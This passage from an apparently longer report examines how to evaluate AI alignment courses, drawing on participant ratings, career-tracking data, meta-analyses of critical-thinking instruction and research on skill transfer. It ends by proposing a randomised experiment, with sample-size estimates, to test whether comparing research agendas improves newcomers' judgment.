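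Participants' accounts suggest that discussion corrects mistakes. Most participants had used AI models to explain difficult papers, and some discovered only in the session that the explanation was wrong. Others found pair work less useful on very technical topics, when neither partner knew the right answer. Participants also valued facilitators who pressed them to think critically, for instance by asking whether what the companies say is true. Such questioning is close to practice in evaluation, but it depends on a good facilitator, and BlueDot did not measure its effect.

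### Ratings and careers

Participants' ratings show whether they found a course worthwhile, but people can apparently like a session without fully understanding it. On the June course, participants rated the interpretability session's readings higher than any other week's, but they also complained about that week the most because the material was so hard.

Harvard (2025) surveyed the 65 students on its autumn course on AI alignment and safety, and 44 responded. Of the 35 who rated the course overall, 28 called it excellent or very good. Students were less happy with the feedback on their work, rating it 3.59 out of 5 on average, slightly below the department's mean. One student complained that the course took current industry work on safety "as gospel" and thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. Others praised the range of views they heard. A single complaint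 is weak evidence that a course teaches students to repeat what they are told, but the standard rating questions would not have detected this problem.

Other recent evaluations have different aims. ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs, reported that the 27 participants in its five-week programme in autumn 2025 rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10. The organisers' four criteria for success are about recruitment, technical skills, joining the community and moving into a career, not judging agendas. BlueDot Impact's blog posts between April and November 2026 include an account of Context Week but, judging by their titles, no successor to the 2024 course reviews.

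Careers are easier to follow than judgment. The organisers of the 2022 alignment course accepted 342 people, of whom 18 (5 per cent) already worked on AI safety. In January 2024, they searched public profiles and surveyed alumni, and counted 123 people working on it roughly full-time (36 per cent, though they reported 37). Of the 105 who had entered the field, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to. The organisers believe that most of the other 20 would not have entered without the course, and that it helped the 85 find good roles sooner.

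Nobody can check either belief without a comparison group. Thomas-Walters examined 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published one. She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be much alike, so a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. The organisers already have the application scores, and many of the careers are public.

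Such a study would be well worth doing, but it would still measure career outcomes, and better judgment could lower a course's placement rate. A participant who has concluded that a team's agenda is a mistake may never apply to that team, while one who has memorised the team's favourite arguments may do well in its interview.

### Research on teaching critical thinking

Outside alignment, researchers have compared students who were taught critical thinking with students who were not. The best-known summary is a 2015 *meta-analysis*, a statistical combination of earlier studies, by Abrami and colleagues. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), the meta-analysis started with 867 results and kept the 341 with the soundest designs and tests. The average effect on general critical thinking was 0.30, which means a student who had the teaching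 has about a 60 per cent chance of outscoring one who did not. In nearly a quarter of the results, the control group did better.

Abrami and colleagues also looked at three ingredients. *Dialogue* covers discussion, debate and questioning. *Realistic problems* include case studies and role-play. *Mentoring* is one-to-one guidance, usually from somebody more experienced. Clearing House Unterricht gives the averages in a companion table:

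| What the taught group had more of | Average effect | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.23 | 43 |
| Realistic problems | 0.25 | 22 |
| Dialogue and realistic problems | 0.32 | 45 |
| Dialogue, realistic problems and mentoring | 0.57 | 19 |

Alignment courses already have plenty of dialogue, and asking where the next ten researchers should go is a fairly realistic problem. They mainly lack mentoring. The last row suggests that an organiser with spare money should spend it on individual feedback before adding another discussion. That inference is shaky, though, because nobody randomly assigned teaching methods across the 19 studies. Teachers who offer mentoring may be better in other ways, or have smaller classes.

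The kind of dialogue may also matter. Teacher-led discussions had average effects of 0.42 with a whole class and 0.41 with small groups. Abrami and colleagues reported no clear benefit for pairs working alone, which is how alignment participants do much of their talking. They had too few studies of many formats to draw conclusions, so this gap in the evidence doesn't count against pairs.

Teaching that lasted two days or less had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for teaching that lasted more than a semester. This is weak evidence that a single two-hour exercise would work, because the higher average comes from only 13 results and the differences between durations were not statistically significant. Studies of short courses may also test people soon afterwards, before they have had time to forget.

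A newer meta-analysis, *Does Inquiry-Based Learning Improve Students' Critical Thinking?* (Harapan, Setiawan and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger average effect, 1.34, across 57 results on teaching in which students ask questions and investigate them. An effect of that size would put the average student in an inquiry class above about 91 per cent of the control group. It would be rash to expect anything similar from an alignment course, because the results varied enormously and the researchers included only articles they could download freely. The advantage was also smaller when the control group had another active method instead of conventional teaching. That smaller advantage is the relevant one here, since a comparison exercise in an alignment course would usually replace some other discussion.

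Poor measurement is a problem throughout this research. Schoute and Alexander, in *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*, reviewed 45 studies and found that 24 measured critical thinking only through students' self-reports. In 14, the researchers set out to improve students' ability to think critically but measured their inclination to do so. Loyens, van Meerten and colleagues (2023), in *Situating Higher-Order, Critical, and Critical-Analytic Thinking in Problem- and Project-Based Learning Environments*, report benefits from teaching through problems and projects but also found unclear measures and missing control groups. For schools, *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically* covers 38 strategies and rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for 16 and lower for the rest.

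Control groups matter because students often improve without the exercises. Huber and Kuncel, in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), found that students' critical thinking improves substantially over an ordinary college education, but that special efforts to teach it across the curriculum don't necessarily add lasting gains. Instructors who tested undergraduates before an alignment course in September and again in June could easily credit the course with gains that came from the rest of the students' education.

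### Transfer to a new subject

An exercise comparing interpretability and oversight is of limited use if it improves participants' judgment of only those two agendas. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (*American Educator*, 2020), the cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham reviews the evidence on whether thinking skills transfer to new tasks, and most of it is discouraging. Pupils who took Latin, which educators once hoped would make them more logical in other subjects, gained no more on general tests than pupils who didn't. Evaluations of thinking programmes usually test students on the kind of task they practised. When researchers have tested students on other kinds of task, they have found either no gains or small ones that faded quickly.

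One classic experiment shows that the difficulty lies in thinking to use a relevant idea. People had to work out how to destroy a tumour with a ray that would also damage the healthy tissue around it. Some had just read a story about an attack on a fortress, in which the attackers' strategy would also work for the tumour, yet they still couldn't solve the medical problem. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, nearly everyone solved it.

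Something similar could happen in an alignment course. A participant learns in week 5 that a clean result from an interpretability tool means little if the tool has missed most of the model. In week 7 she reads that a team of human testers found no dangerous behaviour, and she doesn't ask how much of the model's behaviour they tested. A facilitator who asks, "Have you seen this problem before?" has given her the same kind of hint as in the experiment. Her answer shows whether she can use the idea when prompted, but not whether she would have thought of it unaided.

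Two of the studies that Schoute and Alexander reviewed, one in a political science course and the other in introductory physics, tested both subject-specific and general critical thinking. In both, students improved more on the subject-specific test. Abrami and colleagues found the same pattern, with an average effect of 0.57 on subject-specific tests and 0.30 on general ones. Part of that gap arises because some researchers write tests that closely match their own teaching. When Abrami and colleagues counted only standardised tests, the subject-specific figure fell to 0.40.

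Interpretability is closer to other alignment agendas than physics is to general reasoning, so participants might find it easier to apply what they learn about interpretability to another agenda. But even experts can struggle to apply their skills in a related field. Willingham notes that neurologists are not good at diagnosing heart cases, though they still do better than novices.

### Whether newcomers know enough to evaluate

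Willingham's work provides the best argument that comparison exercises come too early. Applied to alignment, it goes like this:

1. Good thinking differs between subjects. Literary critics and mathematicians, for example, have different standards of evidence.
2. Some principles hold everywhere, but people who learn one in one setting often fail to notice that it applies in another.
3. People who do notice still need to know the subject before they can apply the principle.
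4. Newcomers to alignment know very little about it.
5. When they compare agendas, they can therefore only rehearse what the course has told them.

Willingham argues for the first three premises, mainly with schools in mind. His example for the third is the rule that a control group should resemble the treated group in every relevant way. Anyone can memorise the rule, but to apply it in a study of learning you have to know what affects learning. He also writes, in Reading Rockets' *Critical Thinking*, that a student who knows little about an issue can't consider it from several perspectives, however often a teacher reminds him to. Participants in an alignment course can likewise memorise "check whether the test resembles real use". To apply it, they need to know which differences between a planted goal and a naturally occurring one would affect an interpretability tool's results, and even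 researchers are unsure about that.

The argument is convincing about overall rankings of agendas but much less so about single steps in a theory of change, because the knowledge someone needs depends on the question. If the facilitator tells a participant that a tool covered only 30 per cent of a model's computation, she can discount a clean result without knowing how the tool works. Ranking two whole agendas takes dozens of such facts, and she can't tell which ones the readings omitted.

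People who favour early practice can offer an argument of their own:

1. People come to understand a concept by using it.
2. Newcomers can't yet invent good concepts for alignment, so the course has to lend them some.
3. As they apply a borrowed framing to more cases, they meet some that it doesn't fit.
4. Those cases lead them to question the framing, and then the agendas that depend on it.

The first premise has good support, some of it from Willingham. Students who learned principles for judging psychology studies and practised them in class got better at judging such studies. Business students who compared two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to use it on a new problem two weeks later than students who only read the stories. A BlueDot participant made the same point by comparing the readings to vocabulary lists in a foreign language, which are little use until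 you try to speak.

The third premise is much weaker. If course designers choose cases to illustrate the split between inner and outer alignment, participants will see few that don't fit it. Practice could even make the framing harder to question. Willingham says that with enough practice, people stop attending to the surface details of a problem and immediately see which principle applies. That is ideal when the principle is known to be true, as a law of statistics is. But researchers still dispute whether "inner misalignment" is a good category, and a participant who has learned to see it at a glance may stop looking for other explanations. Practice will lead participants to evaluate the framing only if course designers deliberately include cases that fit it poorly.

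The two views predict different results:

| | If newcomers lack knowledge | If evaluation begins with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Same time spent on extra reading or on comparing agendas | The readers judge better | The people who compared judge better |
| An agenda the course left out | Earlier practice helps little | Earlier practice helps, at least with similar agendas |
| People who know the field well | They judge well even with little practice in comparing | They may still judge poorly |

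BlueDot's results are consistent with both views. Jones thought that participants had learned the course's content very well but that their research taste was only okay. Someone who favours practice can conclude that knowledge wasn't enough. A follower of Willingham can reply that people who remember the gist of RLHF but not its steps lack the knowledge he means.

The experiments with contrasting cases are more informative about the first row, because neither practice nor explanation worked well alone. But they didn't test whether students could criticize the concepts they were taught.

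For the third row, the *TASTE* study is some evidence against relying on knowledge alone. The AI safety researchers in the study disagreed more often because they had different expectations and priorities than because they had misread a proposal or didn't know earlier work. Two people who learn more facts about an agenda may therefore disagree almost as much as before, though either could have good reasons for their view.

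### An experiment that could separate the two views

A large course could test the first two rows directly. The organisers would randomly assign half the cohorts to do three comparison exercises and the other half to spend the same time on extra readings about the same agendas. At the end, all participants would read a page of facts about an agenda the course hadn't covered. They would say whether it deserved more researchers and why, then answer again after the facilitator changed one fact. Graders who didn't know which cohorts had done the exercises would mark the reasons and ignore which agenda each person preferred. A short quiz would show whether the cohorts given extra readings had learned more facts.

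The study would have to be fairly big. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, the average in the 2015 meta-analysis, the organisers would need about 350 people, split into two equal groups, if everyone's answers were independent. Under the same assumptions about cohorts as in the reading-order experiment, they would need half as many again, or about 525. If only two-thirds stayed to the end, as in June 2024, they would have to start with nearly 800. They could get that many by combining several rounds. To detect an effect of 0.57, the average for programmes with mentoring, they would need to start with only about 220.

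Drop-outs could still bias the result, because if the comparison exercises drove away the least confident participants, those who remained would look better even if nobody had learned anything. The organisers should invite everyone they originally assigned, including those who left, to take the final test, and pay them for their time. They should also repeat the test with a different agenda three months later, when participants will have forgotten much of what they were told in the course.
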